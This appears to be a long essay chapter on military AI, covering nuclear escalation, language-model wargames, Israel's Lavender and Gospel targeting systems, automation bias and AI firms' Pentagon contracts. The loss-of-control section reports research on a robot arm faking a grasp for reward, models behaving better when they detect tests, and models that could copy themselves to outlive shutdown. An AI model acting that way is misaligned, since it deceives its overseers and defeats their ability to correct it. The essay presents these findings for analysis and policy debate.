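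Nobody can measure a change of 1 in 50,000, or even 1 in 1,500, in the chance of nuclear war. The estimates Aguirre cited for a nuclear war between great powers in the next few decades range from 0.5% to 20%. His calculation shows that nuclear war is so much worse than ordinary war that even a tiny effect on its likelihood can outweigh thousands of soldiers' lives, but it doesn't show whether autonomous weapons have such an effect, or in which direction. If they made nuclear war slightly less likely, the same arithmetic would be a strong argument for building them.

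Bogosian gave reasons to think autonomous weapons might prevent some wars. A country can accept money for a lost machine more easily than for dead soldiers, so a clash between machines might end without a war. An army that reacts instantly is also harder to surprise, which could discourage an attack. He still expected escalation to become a somewhat bigger problem overall, because machines react faster and can fail in confusing conditions.

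An incident in June 2019 supports both sides. Iran shot down an unarmed American surveillance drone, and President Trump approved air strikes in response but then cancelled them, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If a crew had died, he would have found it much harder to hold back. But an Iranian commander said that his forces had spared a crewed American plane nearby. The absence of a crew may have made Iran more willing to shoot and the United States less willing to retaliate.

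### Six ways AI could make nuclear war more likely

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who worked at CSER in Cambridge, compared the dangers of drone swarms with those of AI around nuclear weapons. They counted an event as a global catastrophe if it killed at least a million people across several regions. They thought swarms were unlikely to do that soon. They found much more potential for catastrophe in the nuclear case, and described six ways AI could raise the risk there. The last column of the table shows whether a treaty against autonomous weapons would help.

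| Where AI comes in | What could happen | Would a ban on autonomous weapons cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Launch decisions | Software authorises a launch, or chooses the targets after a launch order | Perhaps |
| Time pressure | Faster fighting leaves leaders less time to decide | In part |
| Supporting systems | AI fails in a power grid or computer network that nuclear forces rely on | No |
| Information | Disinformation misleads leaders in a crisis | No |
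| Cyberattack | AI helps someone break into nuclear command systems | No |
| Deterrence | Naval drones follow submarines that carry nuclear missiles | Only if the drones are armed |

Handing the launch decision to a computer is the most frightening of these possibilities, but few states seem to want it. The Soviet Union came close with Perimeter, a system that officers could switch on in a crisis. If it then detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the Kremlin, it could launch the country's missiles almost automatically, with only a few people still involved. American officials have said that a person will always take part in launch decisions, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of them.

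Time pressure is harder to rule out by agreement. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If AI speeds up the fighting around a crisis, someone in Petrov's position may have less time to judge whether a warning is real. Maas and colleagues add that leaders may rush if they believe the enemy's AI is fast, even if it is unimpressive.

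The submarine example shows how AI could cause a war while working perfectly. A state keeps nuclear missiles on submarines so it can retaliate even after losing its missiles on land. If a rival had enough cheap naval drones, even unarmed ones, to follow every submarine, it might believe it could destroy them all at once. The state that owned the submarines might fear this and fire first.

Maas and colleagues distinguish such deliberate attacks from several kinds of unintended escalation. Leaders may act on false information, or a third country may provoke two others into fighting, perhaps by breaking into one side's command system. Human and machine failures can also combine to set off weapons without anyone making an informed decision. Most of these dangers do not require an autonomous weapon, which weakens Aguirre's case for targeting these weapons but adds to the reasons for worrying about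 military AI in general.

### Wargames with language models

Several research groups have put AI models in charge of imaginary states to see how they behave in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns, with both sides moving at the same time. On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do, then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions, described in words, ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident. Only that model was told about the accident.

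| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

The percentages are based on only 14 appearances by each model, counting both sides when a model played itself, so GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice. Both times it had chosen something less drastic, and the accident rule escalated its choice to all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

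GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances in games without a deadline, but in every game with one. An army that had tested the model only in games without a deadline would have thought it cautious.

The results are weaker evidence about autonomous weapons than they might seem from the percentages. The models played heads of state, who could win by taking territory, and Payne had given one of the two leaders a risk-tolerant character. No people played the same game, so it is unclear how much more restrained they would have been. Payne does cite a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. He reports that the models were significantly more aggressive.

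The accident rule bears most directly on autonomous weapons. A country whose drone fires by mistake knows it was a mistake, but the country under attack sees only the attack. Accidents occurred in 86% of Payne's games, and some models tried to exploit the reputation for recklessness an accident had given them. Payne set the accident rate himself, so the experiment shows how a mistake can spread but not how often real weapons would make one.

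In another experiment, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) tested whether a model's judgement depends on the language of the question. Two fictional states compete for a resource, and only one of them has nuclear weapons. Nine models chose how much pressure to apply on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 was a nuclear launch that won the game. The experimenters changed only the language of the prompt. If translation alone can change the advice, a general has little reason to treat it as a considered judgement.

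The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tested Aguirre's premise more directly in a wargame published in 2020. Human players commanded forces with many autonomous systems, and the speed of the machines led to escalation the players had not intended. One wargame shows only that this can happen. Still, because the break-even points are so low, a plausible mechanism is enough reason for concern. Someone who finds Bogosian's account of clashes without casualties equally plausible could reasonably remain undecided.

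### How an army could lose control

A war can escalate even if every weapon does what its designers intended. Safety researchers also fear that people will lose control of the systems themselves. A commander wants to know how a weapon will behave, but an enemy who also knows can lure it into a trap or stay just outside the conditions in which it fires. Armies therefore have a reason to prefer weapons that adapt and improvise, even though their own officers will be less able to predict them.

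One LessWrong commenter thought this conflict was mostly illusory. Computer security specialists treat any behaviour they do not understand as a flaw that an attacker might exploit, and they use randomness only narrowly, as in secret keys. By the same logic, a drone could vary its route at random while following fixed rules about what to attack. This is a good answer for routes but less convincing for targets, because an enemy who learns a fixed rule can disguise vehicles to evade it.

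Speed makes the problem worse. If one side's drones fire as soon as they detect a threat, an opponent whose drones wait for permission will lose its drones. Both sides therefore have a reason to stop requiring permission, and their machines may then react to each other in ways neither army has tested. Bogosian compared this to a "flash crash", in which trading programs drive share prices down within minutes. He added that flash crashes rarely cause recessions, so brief fights between machines might rarely cause wars. But nobody can undo a missile strike, whereas a stock exchange can suspend trading and cancel some trades.

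The argument so far rests on the assumption that each machine pursues the goal its designers gave it. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) describes how training can give a machine a different goal. In one experiment, people watched a robot arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The arm learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. In another, an agent practised reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still went right instead of going to the coin.

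A targeting system could fail in the same way. If most of the trucks carrying weapons in its training videos were driving at night, the system might learn to look for any truck driving at night. It would do well on tests with similar videos, and a more capable version would find such trucks even more efficiently, including those of farmers going to market. This is why CNAS separates misalignment, where a system has learned the wrong goal, from ordinary unreliability. Better capabilities tend to fix unreliability but can make misalignment more harmful.

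Tests may also miss misalignment because some models behave better when they detect signs of a test. CNAS reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, showed this awareness more than 80% of the time in some evaluations, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often.

CNAS thinks the problem may be worse in war than elsewhere, because enemies deliberately create situations that nobody prepared for. Armed forces also need systems that keep secrets, deceive opponents and help to use force, but only when the right person has authorised it. Training a model to follow such distinctions is harder than training it to be honest and harmless with everyone. However, CNAS acknowledges that little research has tested whether military settings make models misbehave, and that by March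 2026 the most serious misbehaviour had appeared in experiments rather than in normal use.

The damage a misaligned system could do depends on what it can reach. An organisation can limit a planning system to making suggestions, or keep a cyber system off the open internet. But the planning system would be more useful with a connection to the command network, and the cyber system with access to real targets. As the systems improve, officers have more to gain from lifting the restrictions. The Pentagon wrote in its AI strategy of January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

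In the worst case, people can no longer correct the system. A model could copy itself to outside computers and keep running after its operators tried to shut it down, or it could pass its faults on to successors it helped to train. CNAS expects that national security agencies may be among the first to face a model that can copy itself, because they are the most likely to use models with the strongest hacking abilities.

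Drones may not be the most dangerous weapons for such a system to control. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, point out that a drone needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, and compare a single drone out of control to an industrial accident. This comparison is less reassuring if thousands of drones run the same faulty software, or if an army has also automated its supply depots. But software that attacks computers needs no such supplies and can copy itself.

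Dubber and Lazar are therefore most concerned about AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks for a state without human direction. They expect states to aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening these services gives a government power over its rivals. A small country might also set one to retaliate if an attack destroyed its government. In June 2025 there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and AI was still weakest at choosing and directing a whole operation. AI agents have become much better at long tasks since then.

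Dubber and Lazar think both groups of researchers have neglected this danger. They complain that safety researchers describe loss of control vaguely and tie it to a future superintelligence, without explaining how the damage would happen, and that ethicists of military AI concentrate on physical weapons and on who would be responsible for a killing. The second complaint fits much of the campaign against autonomous weapons, which has concerned machines that kill people directly. A critical scholar could answer that the problem in this scenario is already that a government has built a weapon to cut off civilians' water, whether or not the weapon escapes.

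The proposed remedies leave most military AI in place. Dubber and Lazar want states to stop cyber agents from spreading, research defences against them, and keep manual backups for essential services. CNAS recommends that agencies test their safeguards on the assumption that a model is working against them, and consider buying from at least two developers so that a fault in one company's model does not affect everything. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety research, supported the CNAS report, and Paul Scharre and Jack Shanahan commented on it. The report predicts that the advantage will go to the country that can deploy reliable AI, and it treats alignment research partly as a way to make military AI usable. Critical scholars who object to military strikes themselves have little reason to welcome a system that carries them out more reliably.

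## Lavender and the Gospel, targeting systems with a human in the loop

In late 2023 two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, began reporting on software that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used to find targets in Gaza. The war had started on 7 October, when Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. The Gospel recommended buildings to bomb, and Lavender marked people as potential targets. A person approved each strike, so neither system is an autonomous weapon under the usual definitions. But one officer who used Lavender said he spent about 20 seconds approving each target.

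### From surveillance data to a strike

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* describes the Gospel, drawing on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. The software processed more surveillance data than intelligence staff could read and recommended sites to attack, including the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. A person looked at each target before the strike, though a former officer said this did not need to take long. Each target file included an estimate of how many civilians the attack would kill, and commanders set a limit. Under "Collateral Damage 5", for example, officers could attack any target with an estimate of five or fewer civilian deaths.

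The IDF confirmed on 2 November 2023 that it used the Gospel to produce targets quickly. Earlier that year, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI-based targeting centre produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. In earlier wars the air force had run out of worthwhile targets within weeks. The figures below come from +972 Magazine, except for the daily rates, which are calculated from them.

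| War in Gaza | Days | Targets attacked | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | about 190 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

Software does not explain the whole increase. The army was responding to a far deadlier attack than before, and it had also broadened what it counted as a target. About half of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were what it called power targets, such as residential towers and public buildings. Intelligence sources said the army bombed these to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The air force said every attack had a legitimate military target.

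For *'Lavender'*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said the Lavender system used surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It learned what known members of the armed groups had in common, then scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of what could raise a score in such a system, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often.

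Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks Lavender probably used "positive unlabelled learning". Engineers give the software a group of people they have labelled as militants and a much larger unlabelled population, and it looks for people in the population who resemble the labelled group. Nobody has confirmed that the unlabelled people are civilians, so the software has no reliable examples of people it should not flag. A source who worked with Lavender's data team also told Abraham that the labelled group included civil defence workers, which made civilians with similar phone habits more likely to get high scores.

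Officers chose the score above which a person became a target. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that they lowered this threshold on days when they had too few targets, and that the system marked 37,000 people at its peak. When they lowered the threshold, Lavender began marking police officers and civil defence staff.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90% were connected to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without looking at the intelligence behind them. For junior militants, officers only had to check that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. They could often tell from a recording of the target's voice. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day.

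Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked men and alerted an officer when one entered his family's home. Sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. Aircraft usually attacked the junior men with unguided bombs, to save the expensive guided ones, and destroyed the house with everyone in it.

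The army also tracked more than a million phones across 620 blocks of Gaza to see which areas people had left and estimate how many civilians were near a target. Human Rights Watch points out that Israel had cut the electricity supply and that the war had wrecked much of the phone network. A family with a dead battery could therefore seem to have left, which would make a bombing look less dangerous to civilians than it was.

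### What the reported figures mean

Staff checked only people whom Lavender had already marked, so the army's 90% is the share of marked people who had some link to Hamas. If that share held for all 37,000, about 3,700 of them had no such link. The true number was probably higher, because a lower threshold lets in weaker matches. A link to Hamas also does not by itself make someone a lawful target, since Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. The critical scholar Marijn Hoijtink said that nobody could verify the army's figure, according to a summary of her comments by Realities of Algorithmic Warfare, a Utrecht research programme.

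If each check took 20 seconds, one officer could approve 37,000 targets in about 206 hours. If each took an hour, a hundred analysts working eight hours a day would have needed about 46 days. The army's targeting centre had hundreds of staff, so longer checks were possible, though they would have slowed the bombing. One intelligence source defended the choice to Abraham, saying that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time and that the army was willing to accept the errors.

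### The army's denial

The IDF told the *Guardian* that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. It also said that most of its bombs were precision-guided, and denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

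Part of this is hard to reconcile with what the IDF's own officers had said. In a February 2023 talk, the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The officer also said, as the IDF does, that people made the final decisions.

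Elliott argues in *Expedient or Reckless?* that both accounts can be largely true. The IDF describes what its software was for and how officers are supposed to use it, while the journalists' sources describe what officers did in the first weeks of the war. Elliott notes that the IDF never explicitly denied the 20-second check. The air force says it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty to review them. He finds careful review at that pace implausible. But his figures give each lawyer nearly 17 minutes per target, which is hurried but much longer than 20 seconds.

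Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in the comments that armies do not need a lawyer to review every target in a large war, and that Elliott trusted anonymous sources too readily. Cox also rejected Elliott's demand for a firewall between the staff who find targets and those who plan the strikes, arguing that the two groups make fewer mistakes when they work together. Elliott answered that Israel had no troops on the ground in Gaza on 8 October, so few of the first targets can have been urgent. Cox is probably right about lawyers, but the most serious allegation is about intelligence analysts, who by the IDF's own rules should have checked every target.

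In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that early reports of operators having only seconds were likely incorrect. They cite a 2024 news report and attribute the outcome to the level of confidence commanders accepted. That explanation shifts attention from the officer at the screen to whoever set the threshold, but it would not make Lavender any less lethal. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence suggests the aim was speed more than accuracy, but that nobody can fully test the claims until the IDF gives access to its systems.

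### Whether a brief check makes a weapon autonomous

Critics of decision support argue that it differs only superficially from autonomy when the person approving an attack lacks the time or information to disagree. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) makes this argument in legal terms. It says that governments have mistaken human approval for an assessment of whether an attack is lawful, and that this has helped decision support spread.

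Suppose Lavender had wrongly marked a man because he was using a phone that once belonged to a militant, and the officer approved the strike after hearing a man's voice. That check could not have caught the error, so the man would have been in the same position if the software had ordered the attack itself. The army made the decision that mattered two weeks into the war, when it approved the lists. That decision resembled a commander's decision to give an autonomous drone a description of its targets and launch it.

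But people still controlled parts of the process that they would not control with a swarm of autonomous drones. B. said that the army cut the permitted number of civilian deaths to five after a week, which made attacking much harder, and then raised it again. Each strike also needed an aircraft, a crew and a bomb. The software removed the shortage of targets, whereas Stuart Russell fears weapons that would also remove the need for people to carry out attacks. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, similarly finds that autonomous weapons operate only when an attack is being carried out, while armies use decision support at several stages of targeting, although the two can blur in practice. A rule for autonomous weapons would therefore miss most of what happened in Gaza.

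Human Rights Watch, which helped found the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, does not count Israel's tools among them because a human separately decides whether to attack. It says the tools still share some of the same problems, such as results that nobody can check. It holds the people who own, build and use the tools responsible, and says that officers who acted on Lavender's recommendations without enough scrutiny may have committed war crimes.

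There is good reason to insist that the officer made the decisions, because a prosecutor can then ask what he knew and why he did not look further. If everyone agreed that Lavender had made them, an officer on trial could use that as a defense. But the blame may stop with someone like B., who followed the procedure he was given, and never reach the people who wrote it.

Still, responsibility depends less on the line between decision support and autonomous weapons than this argument assumes, because a court can also question a commander who launched an autonomous weapon. The line is more useful for deciding what a treaty should prohibit than for deciding whom to punish. A better test of decision support than whether a human is present would be how often that human rejects the system's targets. If a system is wrong about one target in ten and its reviewers reject one in a thousand, they are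 missing almost all of its mistakes. Tal Mimran, an Israeli legal scholar whom Elliott cites, says that lawyers and commanders did send some targets back, but he doesn't say how often.

### Evidence on automation bias

Experiments can show whether people given more time would use it to disagree. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had 135 people play a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians, and then had to recall the symbol on one of them. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and participants did not know that its responses were random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire.

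On their own, participants were right 72% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 54%, barely better than chance. They did not follow the robot blindly, since they were more likely to reverse wrong answers than right ones. If they had reversed both equally often, accuracy would have fallen to about 46%. They also had only a fading memory to check the robot's answer against, and people who are unsure what they saw have some reason to listen to a second opinion.

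Military training may help people judge when to follow advice. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets ten aircraft to identify as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each, and then offered them advice, sometimes wrong, from either an AI or a human analyst. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries. The cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as the public did. They switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases against 4.6%), but whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them.

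This is encouraging, but people can switch less without judging better. The cadets got 77% of the practice identifications right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would give. People who are good at a task have less reason to take advice, and someone who never switched would also ignore correct warnings. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the plane as civilian, and the crew rejected that identification.

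Motivation also seems to matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four that found no bias had tested experts on work that resembled their own jobs. In a military field study, *Robots in the moral loop*, participants who received moral advice from a robot often wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. Those comments are evidence of what they thought of the advice, but people can distrust a machine's ethics and still accept its identification of a target.

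Officers in Gaza were experts doing their own job, which on this evidence should have made them more careful, but the reported procedure did not require it. B. told Abraham that superiors shouted at them for more targets, and that they stopped checking properly once Lavender seemed to get most cases right. Automation bias may have played a part, since Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more such errors with consistently accurate systems. But automation bias describes people who could check and don't. The rule B. was following did not require him to check, and better training for officers would not have changed it.

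### Blaming the algorithm

Some critics think the attention to Lavender was a mistake. Zhanpei Fang, a doctoral student who works on machine learning, argues in *Ghost in a rhetorical machine* that people who describe Gaza as killing by algorithm have accepted the army's picture of a powerful machine. Fang says this leads them to argue about whether the software is accurate enough, when officials had already chosen the labels, the tolerable error rate and the policy of bombing homes. "Exactly zero human agency has been removed", Fang writes. American forces had used computers to produce target lists in Vietnam, and Fang sees little new in Lavender except the cover it offers. Alex Hanna (2024), research director at the DAIR institute, agrees in *Lavender, "The Gospel", and the Scale of AI War* that "the technology is not the issue". Hanna is more concerned with deniability and the drive to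 do everything on a larger scale.

Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, uses the language that Fang warns against. He calls AI an "active participant" in atrocity and describes people delegating decisions to kill to opaque systems. Like Fang, he worries that states use AI to deflect blame, but they disagree about whether calling the software a participant exposes that evasion or helps it.

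A rough calculation supports Fang on the harm from each strike. With a limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike, the policy allowed up to 1,500 deaths among families and neighbours in 100 strikes on suspected junior militants. If Lavender was wrong about ten of the targets, those ten men would also have been killed by mistake. Perfect software would have spared them, and their households if nobody had then bombed their homes, but the policy would still have allowed up to 1,350 civilian deaths in the other 90 strikes. These figures are limits, not a count of the dead, but they show why an argument about the error rate can miss most of the problem.

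Fang is less convincing on scale. The army could not have attacked so many junior militants at home without a quick way to find them, and its commanders said that people were the bottleneck. Fang also writes that the system seemed to treat every adult Palestinian man as a target, but the 37,000 people it marked are a small minority of the men in Gaza. The army decided how many people it was willing to kill in each home, but the software helped determine how many homes it could attack.

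### How AI researchers responded

AI researchers were divided over Gaza before the first report on the Gospel appeared. In mid-November 2023, nearly 200 people signed an open letter from the "Responsible AI Community". They included Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who had both criticised FLI's pause letter, as well as Sarah Myers West of AI Now and Hanna. The signatories condemned Israel's violence against Palestinians and the use of AI to make killing more efficient, and called for an end to technology support and defence contracts for Israel.

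Goldman (2023), in *AI community fractured over Israel-Hamas war*, interviewed Israeli and Jewish researchers who objected, some of whom worked in AI ethics. They pointed out that the signatories had not mentioned the hostages or the Hamas massacre. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, said that AI helped missiles hit their intended targets instead of random people, and that it was probably helping to find the hostages. Eran Toch of Tel Aviv University said the letter left Israeli members of the critical AI community feeling very alone. Talia Ringer, an Israeli-American computer scientist in Illinois, did not find the letter itself very objectionable but described losing friends over how colleagues had reacted to the attack.

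This split was mainly within AI ethics, not between critical scholars and safety researchers, and it concerned Israel and Hamas at least as much as software. After the reports on the targeting systems, critical scholars turned to the software itself. Lucy Suchman wrote a response to the Gospel report for AI Now, and Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht, called for regulation of decision support. *Artificial Genocidal Intelligence*, by the digital rights group Access Now, went further and demanded a ban on software that generates targets. The group also complained that talk of AI escaping human control had drawn attention away from fairly simple surveillance systems that were already helping to kill people.

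In an essay published about seven months into the war, Fang accused AI safety researchers of saying nothing, asked where the field's "thought leaders" were, and called the growing interest in hypothetical alignment problems wilfully blind, if not malicious. Fang did not survey what safety researchers or their organisations had said, so the essay is evidence of how one critic saw them but does not establish that they were silent. FLI's best-known demands, in its 2015 letter and 2018 pledge, were about weapons that act without a human decision, so an army could have kept to both while using Lavender as the officers described.

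The case contains a problem familiar to safety researchers, who worry about machines that pursue a measurable substitute for what people want. One member of the Israeli targeting centre told +972 Magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Here an organisation was pursuing the substitute, the number of targets, and the software made that number easy to increase.

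### Ukraine and the war with Iran

Other armies use decision support in ways that are easier to defend. Opinio Juris' *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024) describes Ukrainian programs, nicknamed "artillery Uber", that combine radar, drone video and other data and send Russian positions to nearby artillery. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has claimed his company is responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. A gun battery is much easier to recognise than a member of an armed group at home with his family, and an officer can often confirm the target on video.

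The largest documented use of such systems since Gaza came in the American and Israeli war with Iran in 2026. Kahn and colleagues, relying on press reports, write that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System extensively, and that information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders reached them in minutes. By the Pentagon's count, the system helped American forces strike about 340 targets a day, compared with Israel's 429 a day in the first weeks in Gaza.

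American officers may have approved targets differently from B., despite the similar pace. Maven shows its operators the intelligence on a possible target, whereas the officers using Lavender did not have to look at the evidence. A daily total doesn't show how long the operators looked at the intelligence or how often they turned a target down, so an investigator would need the approval times and a record of the rejected targets.

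## AI companies take military contracts, 2024 and 2025

Lavender and the Gospel are specialised military software. The Israeli army has also used foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models behind chatbots, to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to this use because such models make many mistakes in Arabic. Private companies build foundation models mainly for civilian customers, and at the start of 2024 OpenAI and Meta still prohibited military use of their models. By July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI all had agreements with the Pentagon.

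### From prohibition to contract

On 10 January 2024, OpenAI deleted "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses. It still banned using its models to develop or use weapons, but it no longer excluded military customers altogether. In June, Anthropic made an exception to its policy to let selected government agencies use its model Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, though not to design weapons. In November, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to build weapons.

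The main agreements came within a year of one another. Anduril, which appears twice in the table, is an American weapons company founded in 2017. Scale AI prepares data for training AI models.

| Date | Companies | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon | Claude for American intelligence and defence agencies |
| December 2024 | OpenAI, Anduril | AI to help defend American forces against drones |
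| March 2025 | Scale AI, with Anduril and Microsoft | Thunderforge, a system to help commanders plan operations |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million |
| July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, xAI | Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each |
| August 2025 | Palantir | Army agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years |

The sums are ceilings, and the Pentagon may spend much less. It committed just under $2 million when it signed with OpenAI. Even the full $200 million would have been about 2% of OpenAI's annual revenue at the time, and the four ceilings together were less than 0.1% of the American defence budget. If these companies wanted military work for the money, they must have been thinking of later contracts.

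### What a venture fund needs

The political-economy explanation starts with the people who finance military technology. A venture capital fund buys stakes in young companies and tries to sell them at a large profit within about ten years. Most of these companies fail or do only moderately well. According to Schwarz's *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2025), about 6% of deals produce 60% of the returns, and most funds hope to get back three to five times what they invested.

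Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 companies and wants five times its money back. Six of them must then return a total of $300 million, fifty times what the fund invested in them. Investors may get back ten or fifteen times their money when a software company is sold to a larger firm, but usually only one or two times when a defence company is sold. A defence start-up therefore has to grow large enough to list on the stock market, and only about 1% of start-ups do.

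The Pentagon was a bad customer for start-ups because it took 18 to 24 months to finalise most contracts, while a start-up has to raise new money every 12 to 18 months and show growth each time. Schwarz argues that investors and their companies responded by trying to change the Pentagon. SpaceX and Palantir sued the armed forces over contracts they had been unable to compete for. Venture firms hired more than 50 former Pentagon officials. In June 2023, 13 companies, including Anduril, Palantir and several venture firms, wrote to the defence secretary asking for reforms to help technology companies sell to the Pentagon.

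They also promoted a sense of urgency. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google with investments in military technology, chaired a national commission on AI that called for faster procurement. Its 2021 report mentions China 604 times. Anduril staff used the slogan "China 27", meaning that a weapon was worth building only if it would be ready for a war with China by 2027. Schwarz, drawing on the political economist Mark Howard, argues that investors can profit from such a prediction even if it is wrong, because a fund may sell its stake before anyone finds out.

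Procurement became looser. The Pentagon now uses "other transaction" agreements much more often. These fall outside the usual procurement regulations, so they are faster and suit start-ups, but they come with less oversight. OpenAI's $200 million agreement was one of them. In 2023 the Pentagon also announced Replicator, a plan to acquire thousands of cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. That schedule is very short for a weapons programme, and it suits venture funds.

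Investment in American defence start-ups rose from $16 billion in 2019 to $33 billion in 2022. Investors valued Anduril at $14 billion in August 2024 and at $30.5 billion ten months later. In a 2024 report for Brown University's Costs of War project, Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, found that the largest military and intelligence contracts with big technology firms in the years up to 2022 had combined ceilings of at least $53 billion. These ceilings overstate what the government paid. But a high ceiling can raise a start-up's valuation even if the Pentagon never spends the money, which is the mechanism Schwarz describes.

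Her account fits Anduril well and Google badly, since Google is very profitable and does not need venture capital. OpenAI and Anthropic are in between. They depend on investors who expect very fast growth, but civilian customers were already providing it. A military contract could also help them by bringing them closer to the security services. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, suggests that leading AI companies gain from such ties because new competitors find them hard to match.

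The lawsuits are also weaker evidence than they look. In its 2016 case, the venture-backed company Palantir was enforcing an existing rule. It won because the Army had ignored a 1994 law that required it to consider commercial products before paying for something custom-made.

### Wars, China and the Pentagon's own wishes

A rival explanation is that governments want these weapons because they expect to need them. Worldwide military spending reached $2.44 trillion in 2023, after the steepest annual rise since 2009, while a large war was being fought in Europe. The Recursive's *Europe's defense tech debate needs context, not moral panic*, a reply to Schwarz, defends venture capital on these grounds, arguing that Europe has underinvested in defence for decades, that private money can help close the gap, and that working fast does not mean working recklessly. China and Russia are building military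 AI without American venture funds, so rivalry between states is evidently enough to produce it.

The Pentagon also approached Silicon Valley before most of the money arrived. Defence Secretary Ash Carter opened an office there in 2015 to work with start-ups, and Project Maven followed in 2017, still years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Some of the pressure for looser rules came from inside the armed forces too. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI companies and found that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its procurement rules. Bowne, who was serving in the American armed forces, recommended that Congress let the Pentagon use other transaction agreements more widely.

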